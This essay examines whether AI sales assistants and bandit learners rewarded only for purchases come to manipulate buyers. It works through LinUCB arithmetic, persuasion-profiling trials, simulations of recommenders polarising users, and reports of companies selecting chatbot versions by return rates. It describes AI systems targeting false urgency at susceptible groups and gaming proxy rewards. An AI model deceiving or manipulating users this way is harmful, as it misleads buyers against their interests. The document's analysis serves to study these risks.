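# Whether AI assistants rewarded for purchases will learn to manipulate buyers, and what a reward that counts buyers' welfare would need

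## How an upper-confidence bandit learns from purchases, and what counts as manipulation

A contextual bandit is a program that learns by trial and error. It receives some facts about a person, picks one action, records the result of that action only, and repeats with the next person. News sites use such programs to choose which story to show a reader, and advertisers use them to choose which ad to place on a page. The measured result is usually a click or a purchase. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", and the gambler who faces a row of them without knowing which pays best. Researchers call the actions "arms".

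The same process can steer a conversational assistant that helps people decide what to buy. Unlike a list of headlines, the assistant can explain and compare products, invent a deadline, or fail to mention a cheaper product. If the learner is rewarded only for purchases, it may settle on tactics that buyers would reject if they understood them. People disagree about how likely this is. Some think manipulation follows more or less directly from rewarding purchases. Others reply that a bandit is a poor model of an assistant built on a language model (a program that writes text), or that the seller's instructions matter more than the learning rule. To judge between these views, we need to understand what the simplest such learner does and define manipulation in a way that applies to programs as well as people.

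### A shop assistant that has to experiment

Suppose an online shop sells kettles through a chat assistant, which uses one of two tactics with each visitor. In plain advice, the assistant explains how the kettles differ and which one would suit the visitor. In false urgency, it also falsely claims that the price will go up in ten minutes. The shop records a payoff of 1 if the visitor buys and 0 if not. Sellers call the result they want, here a purchase, a conversion.

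The shop sees only how a visitor responded to the tactic it used, so it never learns whether someone who left after plain advice would have bought under false urgency. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010), which introduced the LinUCB algorithm, stresses this gap because it forces the learner to experiment. A tactic that sells to one visitor in ten will fail with all of its first five visitors 59% of the time, so an assistant that always repeated whatever had sold best so far could discard a good tactic after a bad start. The learner therefore has to explore, which means sometimes using a tactic that looks worse to find out more about it. Any harm from these trials falls on the visitors who get that tactic.

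The crudest way to explore, called ε-greedy, is to pick the best-looking arm most of the time and a random arm in a small fraction ε of rounds. Upper-confidence methods target their exploration. They add a bonus to each arm's estimated payoff, which is large when the arm has little data, and pick the arm with the highest total.

### LinUCB worked by hand

LinUCB is an upper-confidence method for payoffs that a linear formula can predict. In the version with a separate model for each arm, every arm gets the score

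x′θ + α√(x′A⁻¹x), where θ = A⁻¹b

and the program picks the arm with the highest score. Here x is the context: the facts about the visitor and the situation, written as a column of d numbers. The mark ′ turns a column into a row, so x′θ means "multiply each number in x by the matching weight in θ and add up the results". That sum is the predicted payoff.

The program calculates the weights θ from two running records for the arm. The record b is a column of d numbers that starts at zero and adds up the contexts in which the arm produced a sale. The record A is a d-by-d table that adds up all the contexts in which the program used the arm, whether or not a sale followed. A starts as the identity matrix, with ones down the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and A⁻¹ is its inverse, the matrix counterpart of dividing by A. θ is a ridge regression estimate, which is least squares with a slight pull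 towards zero. The term with the square root is the confidence bonus. It shrinks as the arm gathers data from visitors like the present one, and the operator sets α to control how much weight the uncertainty gets.

After the visitor buys or leaves, the program updates only the chosen arm's records. It adds xx′, the table of products of every pair of entries in x, to A. It also adds the payoff times x to the column b, so b increases by x after a sale and otherwise stays the same.

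With a single feature that always equals 1, the matrices become ordinary numbers, and a round takes only a few lines of arithmetic. A is one plus the number of tries, and b is the number of sales. Suppose α is 0.5 and the shop has used plain advice 99 times, with 10 sales, and false urgency 3 times, with none.

| Tactic | Tries | Sales | A | Predicted payoff | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
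| Plain advice | 99 | 10 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| False urgency | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| False urgency after 10 failures | 10 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0.151 | 0.151 |
| False urgency after 11 failures | 11 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0.144 | 0.144 |

LinUCB picks false urgency, which has yet to sell anything. Each further failure adds 1 to A and shrinks the tactic's bonus. After ten failures the tactic still scores slightly higher than plain advice, and LinUCB switches to plain advice only after the eleventh. But if the fourth visitor to hear the false deadline had bought a kettle, the tactic's score would have jumped to 0.42, and LinUCB would have kept choosing it until its 22nd try even if nobody else had bought. The bonus for plain advice also shrinks as it gathers more data, so if plain advice keeps selling to one visitor in ten, LinUCB tries false urgency again about 28 visitors after the switch.

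These scores don't depend on what the two tactics are. LinUCB handles them only as labels, each with its own set of records, so swapping the labels would not change the arithmetic.

The choice of α determines how many people hear an untested line before the program drops it. Li and colleagues show that, if payoffs are linear and independent, the prediction lies within the bonus of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ when α = 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2). For 95% confidence, α is about 2.36, and the program in the kettle shop would return to plain advice only after false urgency had failed 49 times. They add that the formula may give a larger α than necessary in practice, and they tuned α on data.

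Real systems use more than a constant feature. Suppose a second feature equals 1 for a first-time visitor and 0 for a returning customer, and all three people who heard the false deadline were returning customers. The bonus is still 0.25 for another returning customer, but it is 0.56 for a first-time visitor because the arm has no records from that group. The program therefore learns separately about different kinds of people, and it can end up giving plain advice to one group and false deadlines to the other if each group buys more that way.

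### What the Yahoo test measured

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on logged traffic from Yahoo's front page in May 2009. For a random sample of visitors, Yahoo had put a randomly chosen article in the main slot and logged whether the visitor clicked. The researchers replayed this log, and the algorithm chose an article at each event. If its choice matched the article Yahoo had shown, they counted the event and the algorithm learned from it. Otherwise they discarded the event. Because Yahoo's choices were random, this method gives an unbiased estimate of how the algorithm would have performed live, provided that visitors arrive independently of one another. The context was six numbers per visitor, which the researchers had condensed from over a thousand facts about age, sex, location and past reading.

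Across more than 33 million events, LinUCB drew 12.5% more clicks than ε-greedy without context on traffic where the system served its current best guess. Most of that gain came from using information about the reader. On the same traffic, ε-greedy with the six features drew 10.8% more clicks than ε-greedy without context, while an upper-confidence rule without the features showed no gain. The upper-confidence bonus helped on the traffic set aside for learning, where the rule without features drew 18.3% more clicks than ε-greedy.

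In an old result about headlines, Li and colleagues name long-run user satisfaction as the goal in their introduction, then define the payoff as a click. The same kind of substitution can happen in shops. Human editors had picked every article in the pool, which probably limited how far clicks could diverge from satisfaction. When the arms are sales tactics, no one has to screen them first.

### What the guarantee promises

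The theory behind LinUCB concerns regret, the payoff lost by not always choosing the best arm. In *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2011) proved that over T rounds, each round being one visitor, with K arms and d features, the regret stays within a constant multiple of √(Td ln³(KT ln(T)/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. Ignoring logarithms, this bound grows like √(Td), so four times as many visitors only doubles the limit on total lost sales, and the limit on the average loss per visitor falls towards zero. They also proved that no algorithm can do better than order √(Td) in the worst case when d² is no larger than T.

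The theorem applies to SupLinUCB, a modified version of LinUCB. In plain LinUCB, the payoffs from earlier visitors influence which arm later visitors get, so the data behind an estimate lack the statistical independence that the proof needs. SupLinUCB sorts rounds into batches by how uncertain the predictions were, in a way that keeps payoffs within each batch independent. For plain LinUCB, *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2015) gives a weaker bound, of order d√T up to logarithms, with a bonus that widens slowly as rounds accumulate. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) proves that, for one way of setting the bonus, LinUCB's worst-case regret exceeds the best attainable by a factor that grows as a power of T. The proof uses specially built problems, and it is still an open question whether the same gap appears when there are few features compared with rounds.

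Chu and colleagues assume that the expected payoff is exactly linear in the features, with one fixed set of weights, and that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and are independent given the contexts. They allow visitors to arrive in any order. The assumption of fixed weights is the most likely to fail in a shop, because customers who have seen through several false deadlines will respond differently to the next one.

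Regret is measured against the arm with the highest expected payoff for each visitor, and in the kettle shop the payoff is a sale. If false urgency sells best, the theorem implies that SupLinUCB will come to use it on almost everyone, except where the two tactics sell about equally well. A program that gave only plain advice would have high regret.

### What an arm can be in an assistant

Li and colleagues treated each article as an arm, and a sales assistant would most naturally treat each product as one. *Conversational Contextual Bandit* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2020) extends LinUCB in this direction. Its arms are items to recommend, and the system occasionally asks a question, such as whether the user cares for basketball news, and applies the answer to every item under that heading. The paper proves a smaller upper bound on cumulative regret than LinUCB's and reports faster learning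 on data from Yelp, a review site, and Toutiao, a Chinese news platform. A bandit of this kind chooses which product to recommend, while someone else or a fixed template supplies the sales pitch.

An arm can also be a tactic, such as the false deadline in the running example, which someone at the shop had to think of and add to the bandit's options.

A bandit's arms can be prompts for a language model. *Multi-Armed Bandits Meet Large Language Models* (Bouneffouf and Feraud, 2025) surveys systems of this kind, in which the reward is a measure of the model's answers. The kettle shop might use one prompt to tell the model to explain the trade-offs and another to tell it to close the sale within the conversation. The bandit picks the prompt, and the model writes the words. If the second prompt leads the model to make up deadlines, the resulting sales count toward that prompt's reward, even though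 the prompt contains no lie and its author may never have imagined one.

An arm can also be a finished reply, where the model drafts several and the bandit picks which to send. Because every draft is new, none has a purchase record, and the bandit has to learn from features of the replies instead. Li and colleagues' second version of LinUCB does this by adding a set of weights that all arms share. If one of those features happens to track mentions of deadlines, and replies that mention deadlines sell more, its weight goes up, even if nobody at the shop listed false urgency as an option. Bouneffouf and Feraud note that a language model can also supply the context by turning chat logs and search histories into numbers, which gives the bandit far more information than the six Yahoo used.

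### Information, persuasion and manipulation

A shop informs a visitor when it says that the steel kettle holds 1.7 litres. It persuades when it argues that the extra capacity is worth another ten pounds for a family of five. Manipulation here means influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, and that they would reject if they learned how it worked.

The first half of that definition is close to how people who test AI systems commonly define manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any attempt to change what someone believes or does. Within that, it distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons the person can scrutinise, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason. False urgency is fairly clearly manipulation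 in this sense. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulative behaviour in language models, lists it among fifteen manipulation strategies because time pressure deprives people of the chance to reflect and check.

Some cases are harder to judge. The message "Only two left at this price" is a lie if the warehouse is full, but it is useful information that most buyers would want if there really are two left and the next batch will cost more. Now suppose there are two left, but the assistant doesn't mention that forty more will arrive tomorrow morning at the same price. The message is true, but if the aim was to mislead, it would still be deceptive under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's AI model should behave and rules out false impressions created through "technically true statements" and selective emphasis. Whether it is manipulation is less clear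 on a view that equates manipulation with hidden influence, because the visitor can see that the shop is hurrying them but can't see that there is no need to hurry.

Philosophers have not settled what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups most accounts into three families, each of which faces counterexamples. The first holds that manipulation bypasses reason, often covertly. But nagging and guilt trips are manipulative even though they are done openly, and if every non-rational influence counts, then so does dressing up for a job interview. The second treats manipulation as trickery that induces a false belief or a misplaced emotion, which fits the false deadline well but peer pressure badly. The third defines it as pressure short of coercion, which covers nagging, though few of its proponents think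 it covers every case. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure fits the examples but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Some philosophers, including Shlomo Cohen, conclude that manipulation can't be defined and that cases can only be judged by how closely they resemble clear ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise calls the line between manipulation and rational persuasion contentious in practice.

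Intent is the hardest part of manipulation to apply to a bandit. Several standard definitions require that the manipulator means to manipulate. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) treat incentives, intent, covertness and harm as the four dimensions of the problem. They define a system as having intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. LinUCB doesn't reason or plan in this way; it learns by adding numbers to A and b. A definition that required intent from the learner would therefore never count LinUCB as manipulative, whatever it did to buyers. The question would become whether the shopkeeper intended to manipulate, and the shopkeeper may not know which tactic the program has settled on. Harm is also hard to establish, because showing that a buyer is worse off requires saying what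 would have happened without the influence, and Carroll and colleagues find no baseline for that comparison free of problems.

We can avoid both difficulties by asking whether buyers would endorse the influence once they understood it. This test depends on how the message worked and what the buyer would think of it if informed, so it applies equally to messages from a person, a bandit or a language model. In 1980 the political theorist Robert Goodin proposed a similar test for manipulation, which asks whether the interference is deceptive and whether it is contrary to the putative will of the people subject to it. Anthropic likewise defines deception as an attempt to create false beliefs to which people have not consented and would not consent "if they understood what was happening". The result is sensible for the borderline message in the kettle shop, because it depends on the visitor. Someone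 who needed a kettle that evening would not care when they heard about tomorrow's delivery, but someone who had meant to compare prices overnight would object.

The test asks for a judgement that most buyers never get to make, and an influence strong enough to sell a kettle may also affect how the buyer later judges the sale. It also doesn't count a well-meant trick as manipulation if the target later approves of it, though many philosophers regard such a trick as at least somewhat wrong even when it does good. Akbulut and colleagues would count that trick as harmful in its process, whatever its outcome. But because the definition requires both illegitimate means and informed rejection, it avoids the opposite error of calling an honest argument manipulative when a customer resents it for having worked. A working definition may also be enough. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports,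 Anne Barnhill has argued that in applied ethics it often matters less to agree on what manipulation is than to identify the feature of an influence that people complain about and ask whether that feature is objectionable.

An endorsed purchase is one that the buyer still stands by when told the relevant facts and how the shop influenced them. A buyer can reject the influence and still endorse the purchase. For example, one buyer might be angry about the invented deadline but keep the kettle because it is good and they wanted one anyway, while another, just as angry, would send it back. LinUCB, with a purchase as its payoff, records the same 1 for both. Any better reward would need a way to measure which kind of buyer the shop has.

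## The view that rewarding purchases selects for manipulation

On one view, a reward that counts only purchases is reason enough to expect manipulation from any capable learner. The argument has three premises:

1. Some of the actions open to the learner are manipulative.
2. For at least one group of people whom the learner can recognise, a manipulative action leads to more purchases than any honest action available.
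3. The reward counts purchases and leaves out harm to the buyer.

The conclusion follows almost by definition from these premises, because the policy that maximises purchases uses, for each group, the action that sells best, and for this group that action is manipulative.

This outcome can occur without anyone wanting it. The shopkeeper might have added a line about an expiring price to a list of twenty openings, partly as an experiment, and never looked at the list again.

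The argument also holds if a manipulative tactic increases sales to just one recognisable group of customers. The tactic can fail with most people and even reduce sales on average. For example, pairing the fifteen manipulation strategies in the CogManip benchmark with twenty customer groups would give 300 combinations, of which only one would need to be profitable.

### Hurried visitors in the kettle shop

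Suppose 10% of the kettle shop's visitors are in a hurry. Plain advice sells equally well to them and to the other 90%. The false deadline puts off some of the other visitors, but it doubles sales to those in a hurry.

| Tactic | Ordinary visitors (90%) | Hurried visitors (10%) | All visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 10% buy | 10% buy | 10% buy |
| False urgency | 8% buy | 20% buy | 9.2% buy |
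| The better seller for each group | 10% buy | 20% buy | 11% buy |

A bandit without context uses only the last column, where false urgency sells to 9.2% of visitors and plain advice to 10%, so it drops false urgency. LinUCB, given a feature that equals 1 for hurried visitors, can learn that false urgency sells to 20% of them and 8% of everyone else. It therefore keeps false urgency for hurried visitors and gives everyone else plain advice. Out of every 1,000 visitors, 110 now buy a kettle instead of 100. To make those ten extra sales, the shop lies to 100 people, 80 of whom buy nothing.

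The tactic survives here because the bandit personalises. A manager who tested false urgency on all visitors would correctly conclude that it loses sales, and might not check how the bandit uses it. Once LinUCB is running, the manager sees total sales rise by a tenth. To find the lie, someone would have to break the records down by type of visitor or read the chats.

The program can gain sales from false urgency even if it is bad at spotting hurried people. When one person in six is hurried, false urgency sells to 8 + 12/6 = 10% of the group, the same as plain advice, and it sells more when the share is higher. Suppose the shop can't observe hurry directly but knows who is browsing on a phone, and that phone users are 40% of visitors and include all the hurried ones. A quarter of phone users are then hurried, and false urgency sells to 11% of them, so LinUCB will use it on every phone user.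 Out of a thousand visitors, 400 hear the lie, including 300 who aren't hurried, and the shop gains four sales. With better data, the shop would deceive fewer people and make more money.

A tenth of visitors may also be a large enough group for an assistant to learn to target, since language models trained on feedback from simulated users have learned to single out the 2% who were susceptible.

### What upper-confidence exploration adds

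The confidence bonus leads LinUCB to try a false deadline on real people before there is any evidence that it sells. This speeds up the discovery of a manipulative tactic that works, but a learner without the bonus can find it too. Suppose the shop has long used plain advice and now adds false urgency as a second arm. One visitor in ten is hurried, and the new tactic sells to one in five of them, so its first sale to that group comes, on average, on the fifth try. With α at 0.5, LinUCB starts by using the tactic on every hurried visitor and gets to the fifth try after about 50 visitors of all kinds. An ε-greedy learner that picks at random in a tenth of rounds uses false urgency on 5% of visitors while that tactic looks worse than plain advice. Only one visitor in 200 is then both hurried and told about the deadline, so the fifth try takes about 1,000 visitors.

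But the two learners end up with the same policy, as long as both have the same facts about visitors. As Li and colleagues point out, ε-greedy keeps trying every arm indefinitely, so its estimates converge on the true payoffs. It will eventually learn that false urgency sells to 20% of hurried visitors and use it on nearly everyone in that hurried group.

In the long run, LinUCB uses false urgency on fewer ordinary visitors than an ε-greedy learner with a fixed ε. If sales arrived at exactly their average rates, LinUCB would use it on about 600 ordinary visitors before the bonus became too small to make up for the tactic's lower sales. The ε-greedy learner keeps using it on 45 ordinary visitors in every thousand, and passes 600 after about 13,000 visitors, though the operator can avoid this by shrinking ε over time. So if the argument is right, changing the exploration rule won't help much,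 because the problem comes from the reward and the list of actions.

Exploration does raise a separate question about who benefits from the experiment. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) traces bandit problems to the design of "ethical" medical trials, which were meant to yield useful data while harming patients as little as possible. The payoff in such a trial is the patient's health, so the people who bear the risk belong to the group that stands to benefit. When an assistant tries an untested lie on a hurried visitor, the visitor bears the risk, but the shop benefits by learning whether lying to hurried visitors is profitable.

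### Persuasion profiling

Systems that learn which tactic works on which person existed before chat assistants. In the early 2010s, Maurits Kaptein, Dean Eckles and colleagues developed what they called persuasion profiles, estimates of how strongly a person responds to each of several influence tactics. An ordinary recommender system selects which book to offer, and a system with a persuasion profile selects whether to present the book as popular, recommended by experts or nearly sold out.

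The case for such profiles rests on how much people differ. Kaptein and Eckles (2012), in *Heterogeneity in the Effects of Online Persuasion*, had 179 students rate fourteen science-fiction novels, each shown with a reason why the site had supposedly picked it. Appeals to popularity and to expert opinion raised ratings on average, while appeals to scarcity had no clear average effect. Yet the estimated effect of popularity was negative for 41% of the students, and statistically significantly so for 13%. Some students who responded badly to one appeal responded well to another. In a second experiment, 70 students came back for three weekly sessions, and the differences between them persisted. Personality questionnaires explained only a small part of these differences, so a seller who wants to know what works on a customer has to try different appeals and observe the responses, as a bandit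 algorithm does.

This is decent evidence for the pattern in the kettle shop, where an average hides opposite responses, though the students rated books rather than buying them. The study also bears on deception, because one of the appeals Kaptein and Eckles wrote was presumably false. It said "Over a million copies sold!", but they had chosen books that were not bestsellers.

*Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting* (Kaptein, 2011) describes an online retail system that learned each customer's profile from their behaviour and adapted its persuasive messages to that profile. The system brought in more revenue than a version that did not adapt.

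A larger trial gave a less favourable result. In *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, Kaptein and van Halteren (2012) worked with a commercial fitness service whose customers wore an activity monitor and had to upload its data. When customers stopped uploading, the service emailed them a reminder. A bandit algorithm chose whether to send the plain reminder or add a sentence that appealed to scarcity, expert authority or the behaviour of other users.

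For each person and each appeal, the bandit estimated the chance of success as (k + Mμ)/(n + M). Here n is the number of times the person has received the appeal, k is the number of times it worked, μ is the success rate expected beforehand, and M is the number of tries that expectation counts as. If μ is 10% and M is 10, someone who responded to two emails out of five gets an estimate of 20%. To choose an email, the bandit drew a random value from the probability distribution around each estimate and sent the appeal with the highest value. An appeal with few tries has a wide distribution and sometimes gets a high value, so the bandit explores without a confidence bonus.

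In the six-month trial, the researchers randomly assigned 1,129 users to four conditions. They counted a reminder as successful if the user uploaded data within 24 hours of opening it.

| Reminder | Success rate | Users who dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reminder | 28.5% | 25.1% |
| Expert authority, the favourite in a survey beforehand | 24.2% | 26.0% |
| Chosen at random | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Chosen by the bandit | 26.3% | 18.9% |

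On these raw figures, the plain reminder did best and the appeal that people had rated most motivating did worst. The bandit's advantage appeared only as users received more reminders. All reminders became less effective over time, but a statistical model showed a slower decline under the bandit than under the plain reminder or the authority appeal. The bandit did not clearly beat random choice (p = 0.13), so variety may be what helped. The differences in dropout could easily be due to chance. The bandit also had little data to learn from, since each user received about nine reminders and there were four kinds to compare.

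Later field results were more favourable. In *Automated adaptive selling*, Kaptein, McFarland and Parvinen (2018) ran three studies on e-commerce sites and found that customers clicked significantly more when the site adapted its sales tactics to them. The method also became a product. *Persuasion Profiling*, a marketing blog post from Cardinal Path, introduces Kaptein as co-founder of the firm Science Rockstars and describes showing visitors whichever tactics had worked best on them before. At least one master's thesis, *Improvement of the contextual multi-armed bandit algorithm for persuasion profiling*, studied contextual bandits for this purpose.

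Critics saw the link with false urgency early. Lifestream Blog's *Behavioral Targeting is Tired. Persuasion Profiling is Wired* quotes a 2011 essay from the magazine *Wired*, which warned that someone who responds a few times to ten-minute offers might end up on a web full of "blaring red headlines and countdown clocks". The essay claimed that people respond to the same kind of argument across different products, so a bookshop could sell its profiles to a clothes shop. According to a repost on the blog cankoklu (2011), it also credited Kaptein and Eckles with making recommendations 30 to 40% more effective, a far larger effect than the reminder trial found.

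Persuasion profiling is not manipulation in itself, since an expert's recommendation may be genuine and relevant, and a customer may be happy to hear it first. But some evidence suggests that a purchase reward favours not disclosing the method. In two experiments, *Means based adaptive persuasive systems* (2011) found that telling people about the persuasive intent can make them less likely to comply. If the same holds in a shop, a bandit that can choose whether to disclose will learn not to. The study also found that letting people help choose the influence strategy can increase compliance, so openness doesn't always reduce sales.

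In all these systems, a person wrote the appeals, but a language model can generate new ones. *A Reinforcement-Learning-Enhanced LLM Framework for Automated A/B Testing in Personalized Marketing* (Feng, Dai and Gao, 2025) describes a system in which a model writes two versions of a message and a learner picks one for each user. The system also adjusts the model's prompt towards whatever draws the most response. The reward counts reactions such as clicks and conversions, and deducts nothing for false claims. Feng and colleagues tested the system on logged advertising data, where it drew more clicks than LinUCB, so the work is better evidence of what people are designing than of what happens to live customers.

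An online retailer has already used something similar, according to *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (Agrawal, 2026), a survey of app notifications. The retailer's language model chose between urgency, value, social proof and novelty based on the customer's segment and past responses. Clicks rose by 12.5% and conversions by 8.3%, mostly among people who had ignored generic messages. The new messages were also shorter and more relevant, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the choice of tactic. Agrawal warns that such a model becomes manipulative if it invents scarcity, and calls for explicit guardrails against this.

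### Where the argument could fail

The premise about the reward is true of any purchase reward by definition, so the dispute is over whether sellers use one. A shop that loses money on returned kettles has a reason to subtract returns from the reward. But in the running example, false urgency doubles sales to hurried visitors. If buyers who got plain advice keep their kettles, more than half of the kettles sold with a false deadline would have to be returned before the bandit switched to plain advice, and people who regret a purchase often don't bother to return it. Refuting this premise would require showing that an honest tactic scores highest for every group on the measures sellers actually use, such as sales net of refunds or repeat custom over a year.

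Whether an assistant has manipulative actions to choose from depends on how its options are produced. A shop can screen its tactics, and a language model may refuse to invent a deadline. An audit would be evidence against this premise if it examined what assistants trained or tuned on purchases wrote to the customers most likely to give in, and found nothing those customers would reject.

The claim that manipulation sells better to some recognisable group is the most open to doubt. The reminder trial suggests that even a learner with several tactics to choose from may struggle to beat a plain message. Manipulation also has to outsell the best honest alternative, which may not be the plain advice the shop started with. Hurried visitors might respond even better to a two-line answer that names the right kettle and its price than to the false deadline. If that answer sold to 21% of them, LinUCB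 would switch to it.

Refuting this claim would take randomised trials that compare manipulative tactics with good honest ones within each group of customers a seller could identify. The trials would have to find no group in which manipulation sells more. An average over all customers can't settle the question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between purchase rates of 10% and 20% among hurried visitors, a researcher would need about 200 of them per tactic, or roughly 4,000 visitors in total, and would have to know in advance to look at hurry. Comparing only total sales in the same trial would most likely show no clear difference between the tactics.

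## The view that a bandit is a poor model of a conversational assistant

The argument that rewarding purchases leads to manipulation treats an assistant as a bandit, a program that picks from a list and counts sales. People who doubt the comparison point out that an assistant built on a language model can say almost anything, learns in a different way, and has usually been trained to be honest before customers use it. But some of these differences remove safeguards against manipulation that a bandit has.

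### How far ahead the learner looks

LinUCB is a one-step learner. It credits each action only with its immediate result, so an action gets no credit for making customers easier to sell to later. Suppose the kettle shop adds a third tactic, in which the assistant talks up shortages and then sends the visitor away to think. Only 4% buy that day, but the talk leaves people anxious, and 20% buy something when they come back a week later, compared with 10% of those who got plain advice. Over the two visits, a hundred people make 24 purchases instead of 20. LinUCB still drops the new tactic, because it records only the 4% who bought on the first visit and credits the later purchases to whatever tactic it used on the later visit.

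The false deadline works within a single visit on people who are already in a hurry, so a one-step learner can learn to use it. With a short horizon, the learner has no incentive to make people vulnerable, but it can still gain by exploiting those who already are.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) uses a simulation to show what a longer horizon can add. A news service made 30 recommendations to each user from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Drawing on studies of social media, the researchers made simulated users more likely to click their own side's articles after seeing one from the opposing side, up to a limit of 75%. The recommender used Q-learning, which credits an action with the later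 rewards it leads to as well as the immediate one.

With left-wing users, the program spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarise the centrist user, so it recommended what that user already preferred.

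Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a bandit-like rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the source that had drawn the most clicks per article. It earned about as many clicks as the program that looked further ahead. Looking ahead therefore led to much more manipulation for little extra reward in this simulation, yet the program settled on the polarising strategy each time they retrained it. The study is good evidence that a learner will find such a strategy where one exists. It isn't evidence of how often one exists with real customers, because they built the polarisation into the simulation.

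### When a one-step learner acts as if it looked ahead

Limiting a learner to one step is harder than it sounds. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built small "unit tests" in which a learner can increase its later rewards by changing its surroundings, although its designers want it to consider only the present. They call this incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist. In one test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

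| Move now | After cooperating last round | After defecting last round |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | ½ | −½ |
| Cooperate | 0 | −1 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round and lowers the reward in the next round by a full point. A learner that maximizes only the current round's reward should therefore defect every time. A learner that cooperates fails the test, because it is giving up reward now for more reward later.

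Ordinary one-step learners passed this test and a similar one about prediction. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that selects among learners. It runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still optimized only the current reward, but those that happened to cooperate scored better and were copied. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating, and more frequent copying made this more likely.

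Sometimes the incentive came back without an outer loop. A one-step Q-learner that picked its move at random in a tenth of rounds cooperated 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five. Because such a learner usually repeats the move it currently rates highest, most of its defections follow defections and earn −½, while most of its cooperative moves follow cooperation and earn 0. These rounds dominate its averages, so cooperating can look as good as defecting. A bandit in a shop with regular customers could make the same mistake, because a tactic used on the same people for months gets credit for sales that its earlier use caused. That would favour tactics that make customers pliable, but also plain advice if good advice earns their trust.

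Krueger and colleagues tried to remedy this with context swapping, which rotates the learners through copies of the environment so that when one cooperates, the next to arrive gets the benefit. In both unit tests this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learners, although small populations with very frequent copying still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in their model of news recommendation, where seeing a story increased a user's interest in its topic and users came less often if the top story didn't interest them. Population-based training improved the predictions of what users would click, but it also made users' interests change faster and further than they would have through the drift the researchers had built into the model.

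### The outer loops that companies run

A shop has an outer loop if it tries several versions of its assistant and keeps the one that sells most over a month. AI companies do something similar with their users. According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company looks at whether people return to the chatbot daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that they find it useful. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that daily and weekly return rates became key measures of success at OpenAI.

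Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected to a version released in spring 2025, which the newspaper describes as too eager to keep conversations going. OpenAI overruled the team when A/B tests, which compare versions on randomly chosen users, showed that people kept coming back.

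If a company selects versions by return rates, it rewards effects that take weeks to appear, even if each training step considers only one reply. This makes manipulation more likely than a one-step model implies, though the pressure is probably weak when people compare two or three versions every few weeks. Population-based training had its strongest effect with many learners and frequent copying, and a program that tests hundreds of prompts a day would be much closer to those conditions. Selecting instead on a year's sales net of refunds would penalize tactics that leave customers feeling cheated.

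Designers can also shorten the horizon on purpose. *MONA* (2025) proposes training an agent on the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. Such an agent has no reason to learn a long scheme that the overseer can't follow, because the scheme earns no extra approval. The agent may still exploit flaws in the reward within a single step, but *MONA* argues that these are easier to fix. The false deadline exploits such a flaw, so the method would protect buyers in the kettle shop only if the overseer marked down the lie.

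### A menu against open-ended text

LinUCB can use false urgency only if someone put it on the list of options or it got in unnoticed through a prompt or a draft. A language model composes its own replies, and it has learned from a vast amount of human writing, including sales patter. This makes manipulation more likely, because the model can use a tactic without anyone having to think of it first, and there is no list to check.

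*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) tests how well models persuade, using Bayesian persuasion, a branch of economics that studies how someone can influence a rational listener by choosing what to reveal. Suppose the kettle on offer suits 30 visitors in 100, and visitors buy it if they think there is at least a 50% chance that it suits them. An assistant that recommends it only to those 30 makes 30 sales. If the assistant also recommends it to 30 of the 70 people it doesn't suit, 60 people get a recommendation that is right half the time, and all 60 buy. In the theory, this doubles sales even though the buyers know exactly how the assistant chooses.

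Cheng and You built environments from records of people persuading one another. In these, the leading models of the time were consistently persuasive and used strategies that matched the theory. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, made even small models significantly more persuasive. These results show skill at persuasion, which is not the same as manipulation. The assistant's rule does not deceive a buyer who knows it, but real customers rarely do, and many of those 30 extra buyers would object if they learned it.

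Open-ended text also gives the model more honest replies to choose from. Some, such as the two-line answer that might sell more than the false deadline, may never have occurred to the person who chose the bandit's actions.

### Sampling instead of a confidence bonus

LinUCB adds a bonus to the options it has the least data on. Companies usually tune language models without anything that steers them towards rarely tried replies. The model samples its replies, choosing each word at random according to the probabilities it has learned. A scoring system rates the replies, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

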